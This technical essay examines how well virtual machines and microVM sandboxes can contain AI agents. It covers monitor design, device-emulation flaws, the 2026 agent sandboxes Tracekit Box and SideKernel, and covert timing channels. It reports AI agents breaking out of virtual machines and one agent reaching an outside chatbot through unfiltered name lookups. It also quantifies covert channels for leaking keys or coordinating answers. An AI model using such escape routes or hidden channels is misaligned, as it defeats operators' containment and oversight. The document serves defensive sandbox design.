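A second layer of protection may help if nobody can be sure that a monitor is free of errors. Stuart Madnick and John Donovan made this case for virtual machines at a workshop in 1973. They argued that monitors are less prone to error than ordinary operating systems because they are "shorter, simpler, and easier to debug". Their other argument was redundancy, because an intruder in one virtual machine who wants data from another must defeat the guest's operating system and then the monitor.

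Donovan and Madnick developed the argument for VM/370 in *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity* (1975). They went further than the IBM engineers who built CP-40 by requiring a reliable system to survive malicious conditions as well as accidents. They also started from the premise that no major software system had yet withstood a determined attempt at penetration. In a conventional system, every user depends on the same operating system, so one logical error in it can undo all the security. VM/370 adds a second security mechanism by putting a monitor beneath several operating systems.

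Some invented figures show how much this could be worth. Suppose that an intruder has a 0.1 chance of getting through the guest's operating system and a 0.01 chance of getting through the monitor. On a conventional system, where everyone shares the operating system, the chance of reaching another user's data is 0.1. With a separate virtual machine for each user, and if the two chances are independent, it is

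0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

The risk falls by a factor of 100. The monitor alone would reduce it by a factor of 10, because in this example it is harder to defeat than the operating system. The other factor of 10 comes from requiring an intruder to defeat both layers, and it depends entirely on the layers failing independently. In general, the second number should be the chance of defeating the monitor once the intruder has defeated the operating system, which may be much higher than 0.01.

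Karger (2009), in *Securing Virtual Machine Monitors*, objected to a common misreading of this case, arguing that a single system can never be as secure in a virtual machine as on its own hardware, because more code has to be correct. In a survey of business technology professionals that Karger cites, 55% thought a system in a virtual machine was as safe as one on a physical server, and 20% thought it was safer.

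This is compatible with Madnick and Donovan's argument. Consider the payroll system that Creasy used as an example. An outsider could reach it through a flaw in its own operating system or, from another guest, through a flaw in the monitor. With the same invented figures, and treating 0.01 as the chance that someone comes in through the monitor, the chance that at least one route works is

1 − (0.9 × 0.99) = 0.109,

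slightly worse than the 0.1 on a dedicated machine. Adding a monitor makes each system a little easier to enter and makes it much harder to get from one system to another. An operator who wants to contain an AI agent mostly cares about the second effect, so Karger's objection does not count for much against using a virtual machine instead of a container. It counts for more against using one instead of a separate computer.

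### Does the argument hold for agents?

Madnick and Donovan were not writing about AI agents, so extending their argument to agents is an inference. The figures are still invented.

Their intruder begins as an ordinary user of the guest, with an operating system in the way. An agent often begins as the guest's administrator, because it needs to install software and change settings. It has no need to defeat the guest's operating system, so the first number becomes 1 and the product is

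1 × 0.01 = 0.01.

The agent is ten times as likely to escape as calculated for two layers, although the monitor is unchanged. CMS users, who had full control of their virtual machines, were already in this position. Madnick and Donovan's redundancy existed only for guests whose operating systems restricted their users.

An operator can restore some of the first layer by giving the agent an ordinary account, or by running it in a container inside the virtual machine, as AISI did in its escape tests. Some tasks then become awkward or impossible, though I expect few such problems for an agent that only edits and tests code in a prepared environment.

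Even then, the two layers may not be independent. Rhode judged that monitors and operating systems have roughly the same weaknesses, since both have to recover from crashes and handle unusual sequences of requests. Karger called monitors "special-purpose operating systems". Someone good at finding flaws in one is therefore likely to be good at finding them in the other.

The effect on the calculation can be large. Imagine that nine intruders in ten never get through either layer. The tenth always gets through the guest's operating system and, having done so, gets through the monitor one time in ten. Averaged over all ten, the chances are still 0.1 for the operating system and 0.01 for the monitor, exactly as before. But the chance that an intruder picked at random defeats both is

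0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

and not 0.001. An operator whose agent is known to be as capable as the tenth intruder faces a chance of 0.1. Averages over past attackers, most of them unskilled, would give that operator far too much confidence.

Two layers are also less independent if they share code. Karger and Safford note that kvm, the monitor built into Linux, sits inside a full Linux kernel. If the guest also runs Linux, both sides of the boundary could contain the same mistake, although a guest cannot reach most of the host's kernel directly. The extreme case is a monitor running under a copy of itself, which Popek and Goldberg's second theorem allows. An intruder who knows a flaw in one copy then knows a flaw in both layers.

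The claim that monitors are small also needs checking for each product. According to Karger and Safford, the Xen monitor ran a complete Linux system in a privileged partition to operate its devices. They argue that this partition must be counted as trusted software, and counting it made the trusted software larger than the guest's operating system. In such a case there is little reason to give the monitor a figure ten times better than the operating system's. That figure is easier to justify for microVMs because they offer so few devices.

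The number of attempts also matters. If an operator runs 100 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of escape, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 10%. Copies of one model will tend to try similar things against the same monitor, so their attempts are not independent and the figure is probably lower. But it can hardly be lower than the figure for a single agent, and operators run agents in large numbers.

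### Layers of different kinds

The best reply on behalf of Madnick and Donovan is that the layers need not both be operating systems. Suppose that a separate machine controls which network addresses the agent's host can reach, and that an escaped agent gets past this control one time in ten. For an agent with administrator's rights in its guest, the chance of getting out onto the wider network is then

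1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

which is the original figure again. The control can be simple, for example a short list of permitted addresses, and it shares little code with the monitor. A flaw in how the monitor simulates a disk gives an agent no obvious help against it. OpenAI's requirement for independent network controls around its virtual machines follows the same reasoning.

Where the control runs matters a great deal. If the control is part of the host, an agent that takes over the monitor can probably switch the control off, and the third number goes to 1. Putting the control on separate hardware avoids this, provided that the host holds no credentials for changing the control's rules. A skilled agent might still find a flaw in the control itself, which is a reason to doubt the figure of one in ten but not to leave the control out.

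A network control also doesn't protect data already on the host. An agent that gets through the monitor may be able to read the memory of every other guest there, and the chance of that harm is still 0.01. The operator can keep other guests off the host by giving each agent its own computer. Rhode's proposal was meant to spare the Air Force the expense of keeping a separate machine for each level of secrecy, which was safe but left much of the hardware idle.

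## Device access and flaws in the monitor's own code

Most operators do not give each agent its own computer, so they depend on the monitor's code to separate an agent from everything else on the machine. Popek and Goldberg left devices out of their proof, although the code that handles disks, network cards and displays makes up a large part of a monitor.

### Why devices are harder than instructions

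A privileged instruction has a fixed format, and the processor's manual defines exactly what it does. A request to a device can be much more complicated. On CP-40 it was a small program for a channel, which the monitor had to rewrite before the channel could safely run it. On a present-day virtual machine, a disk write typically goes as follows:

1. The guest's driver, the part of its operating system that operates the disk, writes a description of the request in the guest's memory. The description gives the location and length of the data and its destination on the disk.
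2. The driver signals to the monitor that a request is waiting.
3. The monitor reads the description, translates the addresses and checks that both the memory and the disk space belong to this guest.
4. The monitor carries out the transfer, often to an ordinary file on the host that serves as the guest's disk.
5. The monitor writes the result into the guest's memory and sends the guest a simulated interrupt.

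The guest controls everything that the monitor reads in step 3. An ordinary driver produces only sensible requests, but a hostile guest can supply any values, send requests in an order that no real driver would use, or change a request while the monitor is reading it. The monitor's device code has to handle all of this, and because it can reach memory and files that the guest cannot, one missing check may be enough for an escape.

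Real devices also keep state, so the effect of a command may depend on several earlier ones. A simulated device often has to copy quirks that old operating systems rely on as well. Programmers have little reason to test the rarer combinations of commands, since ordinary guests never produce them, but an agent searching for flaws will try them deliberately.

Isolation is harder when devices can write to memory directly. Walker's *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* reviewed the US Defense Department's work on secure systems in 1980. It explained that all device-handling software on the PDP-11 had to be trusted because devices had direct access to memory. Honeywell sold a minicomputer with an optional module that checked devices' memory accesses as it did the processor's. With the module, device software on that machine did not need the same trust.

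### The attack on VM/370

*Penetrating an Operating System* (Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips, 1976), published in IBM's own journal, describes an organised attempt to break VM/370. The testers, from IBM and the software contractor System Development Corporation, wanted to learn which design techniques would make data safer, so they cared more about the kinds of flaw they found than the number.

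IBM distributed VM/370 with its source code, so the testers could read the monitor as well as experiment on it. They studied the design, listed places where it might fail, and tested each suspicion. When they confirmed a flaw, they looked for others like it.

Most of the weaknesses involved input and output, where the monitor used complex code to translate channel programs. The code that separated memory and privilege was simple, which fits the testers' conclusion that VM/370's relative simplicity was its best protection.

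The study covered one version of VM/370, and IBM could repair the flaws reported to it. Still, the study's findings are hard to reconcile with Creasy's statement five years later that no virtual machine could compromise another. He was describing the design rather than the code the testers had attacked.

An AI agent in a virtual machine is in much the same position as those testers. The most common monitors on Linux are open source, so the agent can read their code, which may already be in its training data. The agent also works faster than the testers could.

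Walker pointed out that a physical lock delays an intruder until a guard comes round, whereas someone who knows a software flaw can usually exploit it quickly and repeatedly, with little risk of detection. A monitor therefore gives operators less time to react than a physical barrier would.

### Putting a kernel under VM/370

One response was to collect all the security decisions in a program small enough for people to check thoroughly. Researchers called this program a security kernel. In Walker's account, it has to check every access to data, be safe from modification by other software, and do its intended job and nothing else.

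System Development Corporation began building KVM/370, a version of VM/370 based on such a kernel, in 1976 and demonstrated it in October 1979. In *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, Karger, Zurko and colleagues compare KVM/370 with a system they later built at Digital Equipment Corporation. The designers of KVM/370 had to keep at least half of IBM's original code. They put the new kernel at the bottom and ran several copies of IBM's monitor above it, one for each class of secret data. Those copies created the users' virtual machines. An intruder who defeated one copy could reach other guests in the same class but still had to defeat the kernel to reach a different class.

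This arrangement was slow because many requests had to pass through a copy of the old monitor and then through the kernel. Before tuning, KVM/370 ran at 10% to 50% of VM/370's speed, depending on the workload. Administrators also could not add a new user while the system was running.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

Paul Karger and Steve Lipner had the idea for Digital's system in 1981. They wanted a secure version of the VAX, the company's main line of computers, that could run existing software. Digital had considered writing a new kernel and a program to imitate VMS, its main operating system. That program would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself, and programmers would have had to update it whenever VMS changed. A virtual machine only had to imitate the VAX hardware, which was simpler than VMS and changed much less often.

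Digital aimed for A1, the highest rating in the US government's criteria for secure computers. It required developers to state the security policy mathematically, write a formal specification of the system and prove that the specification satisfied the policy. They then had to show, less formally, that the code matched the specification.

The VAX failed Popek and Goldberg's condition because several sensitive instructions did not interrupt. Digital changed the microcode so that they did. The VAX also had four levels of privilege, and VMS used all of them, which left none for the monitor. Digital made the guest's two highest levels share one real level and kept the top real level for the monitor. This did not weaken VMS's security, because VMS already let any program at its second level move to the first.

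Devices needed a more drastic change. Programs on the VAX operated devices through special memory locations, as on the PDP-11, so the kernel would have had to intervene every time a guest accessed one of those locations. Karger and colleagues gave up on exact imitation and instead had the guest store the details of a request in agreed places, then execute one privileged instruction that called the kernel to carry out the whole request.

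The change reduced both the delays and the number of device details the kernel had to reproduce, but engineers had to write new drivers for VMS and for ULTRIX, Digital's version of Unix. Karger and colleagues put that work at "a small number of engineer-years". The drivers ran inside the guests, so nobody had to trust them. CMS had taken a similar shortcut on CP-67. In Popek and Goldberg's terms, both designs gave up some equivalence and kept resource control. That is a good trade-off for a sandbox, because an agent does not need its disk to behave like any real disk model.

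The team left out many other features to keep the kernel simple. The kernel could not run under a copy of itself. Every active virtual machine got a fixed amount of real memory, so the kernel never had to move a guest's pages to disk. This limited how many guests could run at once. Kernel files had a fixed size. Guests could use terminals, disks, tapes and printers, but had no fast network connection.

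Even so, the kernel came to 48,785 executable statements. By the paper's count, device drivers, virtual controllers, terminals, printers, volumes and files together took 16,478 of these, or about 34%. The part that simulated sensitive instructions and delivered interrupts to guests took 4,873, or about 10%. The whole kernel ran at the processor's highest privilege level, so the hardware would not have stopped an error in the printer code from damaging the rest of the kernel.

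To limit such errors, the programmers arranged the kernel in layers and did not allow a lower layer to call a higher one. Every change, however small, went through a design review and a code review. The team kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory and off Digital's internal network.

The formal specification was unfinished in 1990 but already about 12,400 lines long. Writing it exposed several bugs in the kernel, partly because it made a second group of people read the code closely. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs did not rule out bugs in the code itself. The team was also still planning its break-in tests, so the paper reports no results to compare with the attack on VM/370.

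The system was fast enough to use, running at 30% to 90% of the speed of VMS on the same computer. About 40 engineers and managers, including the kernel's developers, worked on it on a typical day. But Digital cancelled it in 1990 without selling it. Karger and colleagues had already warned that export controls on A1 systems could shrink the market so far that a company might not recover its costs. More than two decades after the first prototype work, *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) still counted layering, minimisation and verification among the project's most relevant lessons.

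### What processors took over

Modern processors do much of the work that Digital's engineers had to do in microcode and software. Intel and AMD server processors return control to the monitor at sensitive instructions. They also apply a second set of address tables, controlled by the monitor, after the guest's own. Older monitors instead had to maintain an altered copy of every guest's tables, and mistakes in the code that did this could break memory separation.

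Another unit checks the memory addresses that devices use, as Honeywell's module did. An operator can therefore give a guest direct control of a real network card, and the hardware confines the card's transfers to that guest's memory. This works well for a few guests with demanding jobs. A host with hundreds of small virtual machines usually simulates most of their devices, because real ones would be expensive and awkward to share.

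The simulation is itself software, and it can be very large. KVM, the monitor built into Linux, handles the processor and memory but leaves most of the devices to a separate program. One widely used program, QEMU, can imitate hardware from several decades. In 2015 the security company CrowdStrike disclosed a flaw in QEMU's simulated floppy disk controller that could let a guest take over the monitor's process on the host. Cloud companies and software suppliers had to patch the flaw even though hardly any of their customers used floppy disks.

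### MicroVMs

Amazon wrote Firecracker for cloud jobs that may last less than a second, and which need neither a floppy disk nor a display. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, compare it with QEMU:

| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Over 1.4 million | About 50,000 |
| Simulated devices | More than 40 | Network, disk, serial port and part of a keyboard controller |
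| Extra memory for each virtual machine | About 131 MB | About 3 MB |

A Firecracker guest with a minimal Linux kernel can start running its application in about 125 milliseconds. Much of the time saved comes from not imitating an old PC's start-up sequence and giving the guest little hardware to detect. The keyboard controller, which exists mainly so that the guest can signal a restart, takes fewer than 50 lines of code. Firecracker's disk and network devices follow a standard designed for virtual machines, so, like Digital's, they do not have to behave like a physical product.

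The 28-to-1 ratio of QEMU's code to Firecracker's overstates the difference in their security. QEMU's total includes devices and processor types that any one virtual machine never uses. Both programs also rely on KVM, which has about 120,000 lines, and counting it on both sides reduces the ratio to about 9 to 1. Both also depend on the rest of the host's Linux kernel. Firecracker's 50,000 lines are close to the VAX kernel's 48,785 statements, but Digital's figure included the scheduler and the drivers for real devices, which Firecracker leaves to Linux.

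The case for microVMs is strong on attack surface, which matters more than code size. Amazon also wrote Firecracker in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors behind past escapes, whereas QEMU is mostly written in C. Firecracker's companion program, the jailer, restricts what the monitor can do on the host, so an agent that takes over the monitor is still inside a sandbox.

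### Two sandboxes for agents

Developers of agent sandboxes have to decide how many devices and conveniences to add back. Two designs from October 2026 made quite different choices.

*Tracekit Box* runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The guest has its disks and one message channel to the host for commands, outbound web requests and start-up settings. Under the threat model, the attacker controls everything inside the virtual machine, including the guest's kernel and the helper program that Tracekit Box installs there. The host, the person who approves connections and the signer are trusted. The signer is a separate program that allows or denies each request and keeps a signed record.

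Without a network card, the guest also cannot look up network names. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent had reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover. In Tracekit Box, the host checks the request before doing the lookup.

An agent still needs the network to install packages and call its model, so a proxy on the host has to read its requests. The proxy, rather than a simulated network card, then has to interpret complicated input. The developers tested the host's code by fuzzing, or automatically feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs. They found and fixed nine flaws. Six were in the proxy, and the worst could have sent a real credential to the wrong website while the signed record named the right one. As on VM/370, most of the flaws were in code that interprets the guest's requests to the outside world.

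Tracekit Box adds about 25,600 lines of code to Firecracker's 50,000, although some of them run inside the guest. The added code controls which sites the agent contacts and which files it changes, but most of it is on the trusted side of the boundary.

In a test on 26 October 2026, the system passed all 13 end-to-end checks in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download the guest's software and start the virtual machine. One check confirmed that the guest had no network card. Others confirmed that the proxy refused a forbidden address and stopped a credential from leaving in the wrong part of a request. Each check was a script covering one case, and *Tracekit Box* acknowledges that nobody had yet told a capable agent inside the virtual machine to escape.

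Its first release also runs Firecracker without the jailer, under the same user account as the program that holds the real credentials. Firecracker's built-in filter still limits which system calls the monitor can make to the host's kernel. An agent that got past both the monitor and the filter might be able to take the credentials. In every run the developers reported, the signer also used this account, so an escaped agent might also be able to forge the record of its escape.

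*SideKernel*, the sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, makes more concessions to its users. It assumes that the agent is hostile, whether because of a planted instruction or the model's own error, and has full control inside the virtual machine. It treats the host and network boundaries separately. At the host boundary, it aims to protect running programs and any files that the user has not shared. At the network boundary, it aims to stop the agent from sending out the user's data or attacking other computers.

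The concessions are based on a survey of 68 people who used coding agents. Of these, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 never had. The share among all users is probably lower, because a third of the sample worked in security. The 33 who had tried a sandbox complained most often about setting up the environment again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it.

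SideKernel therefore shares the user's current folder with the guest automatically. It also makes any network port the agent opens available on the host, and lets the user copy and paste between host and guest. The paper acknowledges that an agent can destroy the shared folder, or use an open port to offer the user a malicious service. Model credentials stay on the host, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests, as in Tracekit Box. Users can block all network access except to the model's address, but cannot yet allow other addresses.

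The evaluation consisted of 23 tests, each of which checked whether a sandbox had a given feature. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other microVM sandboxes passed 12. SideKernel's developer ran the tests, with pass criteria set in advance. The tests measure convenience reasonably well but barely measure isolation. Two of them checked whether the clipboard worked across the boundary, and every such feature gives the host more guest input to interpret. Nobody had carried out a formal security review.

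The stricter design is not always safer, because people may turn off a sandbox whose boundary is awkward to work with. For an agent that edits code on a laptop, SideKernel is a large improvement over no sandbox. An operator who runs agents with strong hacking skills has more reason to accept Tracekit Box's restrictions, and should add the jailer.

### After the August 2026 escapes

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported that a cyber-capable model had repeatedly broken out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) wrote of such containment, "It won't work".

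The verdict is persuasive for the kind of virtual machine that Trail of Bits tested, but it goes too far if it means every virtual machine. In the passage Schneier quotes, the testers blame the size of the attack surface and note that even running with a display adds to it. Their result doesn't show how the same model would do against a microVM with no display and only a few devices. Even so, an operator who wants to contain a model of this kind now has the burden of showing that the monitor is secure, and can no longer take its reputation as evidence.

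The obvious response is to remove devices. An agent that writes and tests software does not need a display, a sound card or a USB controller, so removing them does not limit its work. Removal is harder for agents that operate graphical programs or need graphics processors for calculation. A graphics processor is a complicated device with a large driver, and Tracekit Box does not support one. Operators can sometimes split the work, with the agent planning and writing code in a minimal microVM while a separate machine runs the part that needs the hardware. The interface between the two then needs the same care as a device.

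Operators can also patch faster, which helps most against known flaws, the only kind that models used in AISI's escape tests. Starting a new microVM for every job makes this easier, because the operator can move to a repaired monitor without interrupting long-running guests. Convenience for developers can slow patching too. Tracekit Box specifies an exact version of Firecracker in its own program and rejects any other download, which protects users against a tampered copy. But users then get a repaired Firecracker only when they install a new release of Tracekit Box or supply the files themselves.

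Patching helps much less against an agent that finds a new flaw and uses it at once, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The defenders' best chance is to find the flaw first, by running equally capable models against the monitor before putting an agent inside. Defenders can instrument the monitor, search for months, and repair what they find, while an agent has only the time and computing power its operator allows. But Rhode's objection to break-in tests still applies, because nobody can tell whether another flaw remains.

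Machine-checked proof is the only reply that could rule out whole classes of flaw, including those nobody has thought of. A computer checks every step of an argument that the code has some property for all possible inputs, which is the kind of assurance an operator needs against a guest free to send anything. For decades, such proofs took too much work for all but the smallest programs. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years. If the effort grew in proportion to length, a proof for Firecracker's 50,000 lines would take about 115 person-years, and it would not cover KVM.

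One way to reduce the work of verification is to prove less code. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li et al., 2021) splits KVM into a small trusted core and a large remainder, then proves that the core protects each guest's data even if the remainder misbehaves. The design resembles KVM/370, which also put a small kernel under an existing monitor, but this proof covers the code itself.

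The other way is to reduce the effort that proofs take. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. One result shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

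These were libraries, not monitors, and the properties were narrower than "no guest can escape". A monitor is harder because several processors run its code at once and a guest can change memory while the monitor reads it. The RISC-V result covers only sequential programs. Still, the code that interprets requests for a simple disk is about the size of a small library, and much of the danger is in that code. Proving that it never reads or writes outside its permitted memory would remove a common cause of escapes. This seems a realistic next step, and it would be useful long before anyone can prove a whole monitor correct.

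If a model writes both the monitor's code and its proof, the operator does not have to trust the model's reasoning, because a separate and much smaller program checks every step of the proof. People still have to read the statement being proved, because a model could, by mistake or on purpose, prove something true but useless, and the checker would accept it.

Finally, every such proof assumes that the processor behaves as its description says. Walker listed the levels at which a secure system can fail, from the security policy down to the physics of the circuits. He rated the risk as high for the specification and the code, moderate for the compiler that turns code into machine instructions, and low for most of the hardware. It made sense to work on the software first in 1980, when testers could break into any commercial system through it. As the software improves, the low hardware ratings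 need another look, because guests in separate virtual machines still share one processor, and a proof about the monitor covers only the effects in its model of that processor.

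## Shared hardware and covert timing channels

Two guests on one processor can affect each other's speed, which can leak information even when the monitor has no bugs and keeps their memory completely separate. Computer scientists identified the problem in the early 1970s, soon after IBM announced VM/370, and thorough solutions have required substantial resources ever since.

### Lampson's confinement problem

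Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs confidential data through someone else's program. The customer can stop the program from accessing other files, but the program needs the confidential data to do its job and might leak that data to its author. Lampson noted that wrong answers at least give the customer evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

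Confinement means that a program cannot leak data by any means. Lampson listed ways an unconfined program could leak it. The program could write the data to a file that the program's author can read, or send the author a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, which the author has to see. It could also vary how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, and another program running at the same time could detect the change in the computer's performance.

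Only the last of these was a covert channel in Lampson's terms, because a computer's load is not meant to carry information at all. Later researchers widened the term, which now usually includes storage channels too. In a storage channel, the sender changes something the computer records, such as whether a file exists, and the receiver looks it up. In a timing channel, the receiver learns from when something happens rather than what happens, as Shmatikov tells students in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*.

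A side channel may rely on the same physical effect as a covert channel, but the leak is accidental. For example, an encryption program might take slightly longer with some keys than with others. Its developer can rewrite it so that its timing no longer depends on the key. The sender in a covert channel leaks information deliberately and can't be trusted to stop, so the monitor or the hardware has to prevent the leak.

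Lampson's simplest rule would forbid a confined program to call any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system would break it. His alternative was to trust the operating system and confine every untrusted program that the confined program calls. The operating system then has to prevent leaks through its own behaviour. To prevent leaks through the bill, it can let the customer fix the amount in advance, as companies do with purchase orders. To hide the program's load on the system, it has to hold the program to a pattern of activity chosen by the customer, by slowing it down or making unnecessary disk requests. Lampson recognised that this might take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding option for customers who could tolerate some leakage.

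Two years later, Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* distinguished leaks through storage, which looked preventable, from leaks through timing, which did not. To prevent storage leaks, a formal security policy can state which records a program may write, and developers can try to prove that the operating system enforces it. For timing, Lipner suggested giving each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. If a program had used two seconds of processor time, its clock would advance by two seconds, however long it had waited for other programs.

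The main doubt about this scheme, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, is that users also have a sense of time from outside the computer. Lipner concluded that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in slides from Portland State University, 2007).

### Why separate memory is not enough

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than main memory. Guests on the same processor usually share at least part of the cache. When one guest works through a lot of data, the cache drops some of the other guest's data to make room, and the other guest has to wait to fetch it from main memory.

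Suppose that a guest's routine makes 1,000 reads, and that a read takes 5 nanoseconds from the cache and 100 from main memory. If all the data is in the cache, the routine takes 5,000 nanoseconds. If a neighbour's work has pushed out a tenth of the data, it takes

900 × 5 + 100 × 100 = 14,500 nanoseconds,

nearly three times as long. Neither guest has read a byte of the other's memory, and the monitor's address tables have done exactly what they should.

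Disks cause the same trouble on a slower timescale, because a guest waits longer when its neighbour has requests in the queue. Guests also compete for processor time and the links between the processor and memory.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* observed in 1992 that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Fixing bugs in the monitor therefore does not remove the channel. Proving the monitor's code correct does not remove it either, unless the proof also covers timing.

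### How much a noisy channel can carry

Other guests, interrupts and changes in the processor's speed all add noise to a timing signal, which reduces the rate at which it can carry data. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can still get the message through reliably as long as there is some effect on performance, however small.

Information theory gives an exact limit for a simple case. Suppose that a sender makes r signals a second, each standing for 0 or 1, and that the receiver misreads each signal with probability p, independently of the others. The channel's capacity, which is the most information it can carry reliably, is

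C = r(1 − H(p)) bits a second,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures how much uncertainty the noise leaves about each signal. It is 0 if the receiver never makes a mistake, so every signal carries a full bit. It is 1 if p is 0.5, because the receiver then does no better than guessing.

With 100 signals a second and 10% errors, H(p) is about 0.469 and C is about 53 bits a second. The table applies this rate to a 256-bit encryption key and to a terabyte of data, about the size of a model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. The other rows use the same signal rate but add noise.

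| Signals misread | Capacity in bits a second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 5 seconds | 4,800 years |
| 40% | 2.9 | 88 seconds | 87,000 years |
| 49% | 0.029 | 2.5 hours | 8.8 million years |

Even when the receiver does barely better than guessing, the key leaks in an afternoon. A defence that only adds noise therefore needs a very large amount of it to protect a key. Messages between cooperating programs can be just as short. For example, the answers to a 200-question test with four options per question come to 400 bits, which take less than eight seconds to send at the top rate in the table.

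The figures for bulk theft assume 100 signals a second, which is slow for modern hardware. In *Hello from the Other Side*, Maurice, Weber, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) sustained more than 45 kilobytes a second without errors between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. At that speed, a terabyte would take about 260 days, giving an operator many chances to notice the activity, move a guest or restart the machine. Timing channels are a serious threat to small secrets and a plausible means of coordination, but a very poor way to steal a model or a large database.

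The US Defense Department set limits on covert channels in *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. It considered a channel of more than 100 bits a second fast, since that was about the speed of an old computer terminal, and one of less than 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings. It also advised that secure systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

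These thresholds work fairly well for documents, since a 20,000-character report takes nearly two days to leak at 1 bit a second. But a 256-bit key takes just over four minutes, so a system could meet the Orange Book's figure and still leak its most valuable data.

Replacing keys often is a better protection. If a channel carries half a bit a second and the operator changes a 256-bit key every five minutes, at most 150 bits can leak before the key expires, and an attacker could not guess the other 106. This works only if the channel is slow, because at 53 bits a second the attacker has the whole key in about five seconds.

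### Leaks between guests in the cloud

Cloud computing made the problem a commercial one, because customers who know nothing about each other may share a processor. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer, Shacham and colleagues, 2009) showed that an attacker using Amazon's service could, for a few dollars, have a 40% chance of placing a virtual machine on the same physical computer as a chosen target, and could then estimate how busy the target was. That study did not extract a key from the target, but *Cross-VM Side Channels and Their Use to Extract Private Keys* (Zhang, Juels, Reiter and colleagues, 2012) later showed in a laboratory that an attacker could recover a decryption key from a neighbouring virtual machine.

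In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in almost all fast processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the caches and affect later timing. If the discarded instructions handled data that the program had no right to read, those traces can reveal it. Earlier timing leaks mostly exposed what a neighbouring virtual machine was doing, but Spectre let attackers infer the contents of memory. A timing effect could therefore defeat the memory separation that the monitor's tables were supposed to guarantee.

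Processor makers responded by keeping the record that guides these guesses separate for guest and host, or clearing it when control passes between them. The separation was incomplete. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which a hostile guest reads the memory of QEMU, the host's device simulator. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack worked against standard software in its default configuration and leaked 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. The researchers found and extracted a disk encryption key in 1,092 seconds.

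At 32 bytes per second, reading a 256-bit key takes one second, so finding the key must have taken nearly all of the 18 minutes. Reading a terabyte at that rate would take about 990 years.

VMScape affected all of AMD's Zen processors up to that time and several generations of Intel's. Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* explains that earlier fixes did not prevent the attack because they took effect when the processor switched from one program to another, and a program such as QEMU can start running after its guest stops without that switch. Linux now clears the processor's record of past guesses before such a program starts running. The same page warns that a guest's ordinary programs might use the flaw to attack the guest's own kernel, even if the host holds no secrets.

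The ETH Zurich researchers reported the flaw in June, and the main Linux distributions had fixes by the time the researchers published. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing protections on its processors can address the flaw. Linux Journal's *VMScape* puts the slowdown from the fix at about 1% in light use and 5% or more under heavy input and output. Hosts that switch often between the monitor and its ordinary programs slow down the most, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300*. The slowdown for an agent that installs packages and rewrites many files is likely to be nearer 5% than 1%, which is still small.

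*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) tested for leaks systematically instead of starting from a suspected flaw. Its 304 test campaigns ran for 88 machine-days and found that, on AMD's Zen 4, the contents of one virtual machine's memory could affect the timing of another's operations. The researchers did not know the cause when they wrote the paper, and AMD kept the details for its own advisory. The tests also found a leak that AMD had said in a white paper did not affect its processors.

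A single computer could do 88 machine-days of testing in three months. That is encouraging for defenders, but attackers can do the same testing, and so can anyone who runs many capable agents. The result also weakens any security proof that assumes the processor maker's description is accurate.

The security company Kaspersky considered a real VMScape attack on modern servers unlikely, noting that realistic attacks of this kind had been rare since 2018 and that encrypting memory makes them harder. The record supports this for human criminals, who can usually steal a password with much less effort. But an agent in a good sandbox may have no easier way out, and it can spend hours on a method that most criminals would find too tedious.

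### Defences and what they cost

To limit timing channels, Digital's VAX security kernel made every clock available to a guest slightly inaccurate, as Hu (1991) describes in *Reducing Timing Channels with Fuzzy Time*. It delivered timer interrupts at random intervals. It also blurred the timing of notices that a disk transfer had finished, because a guest can use any regular event as a clock.

A guest with an imprecise clock cannot easily tell a short delay from a slightly longer one, so it has to wait for larger differences, which slows the channel. The guest also waits longer for its devices, and software that needs exact timing may not work properly. Some customers might not accept these drawbacks, so the kernel's design included a special privilege, listed by Karger and colleagues, that let a manager switch off the covert channel defences.

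The kernel handled many storage channels with less overhead. It set aside a fixed amount of memory for each of its internal tables at startup and avoided shared pools that guests might exhaust. A shortage therefore could not reveal to one guest what other guests were using.

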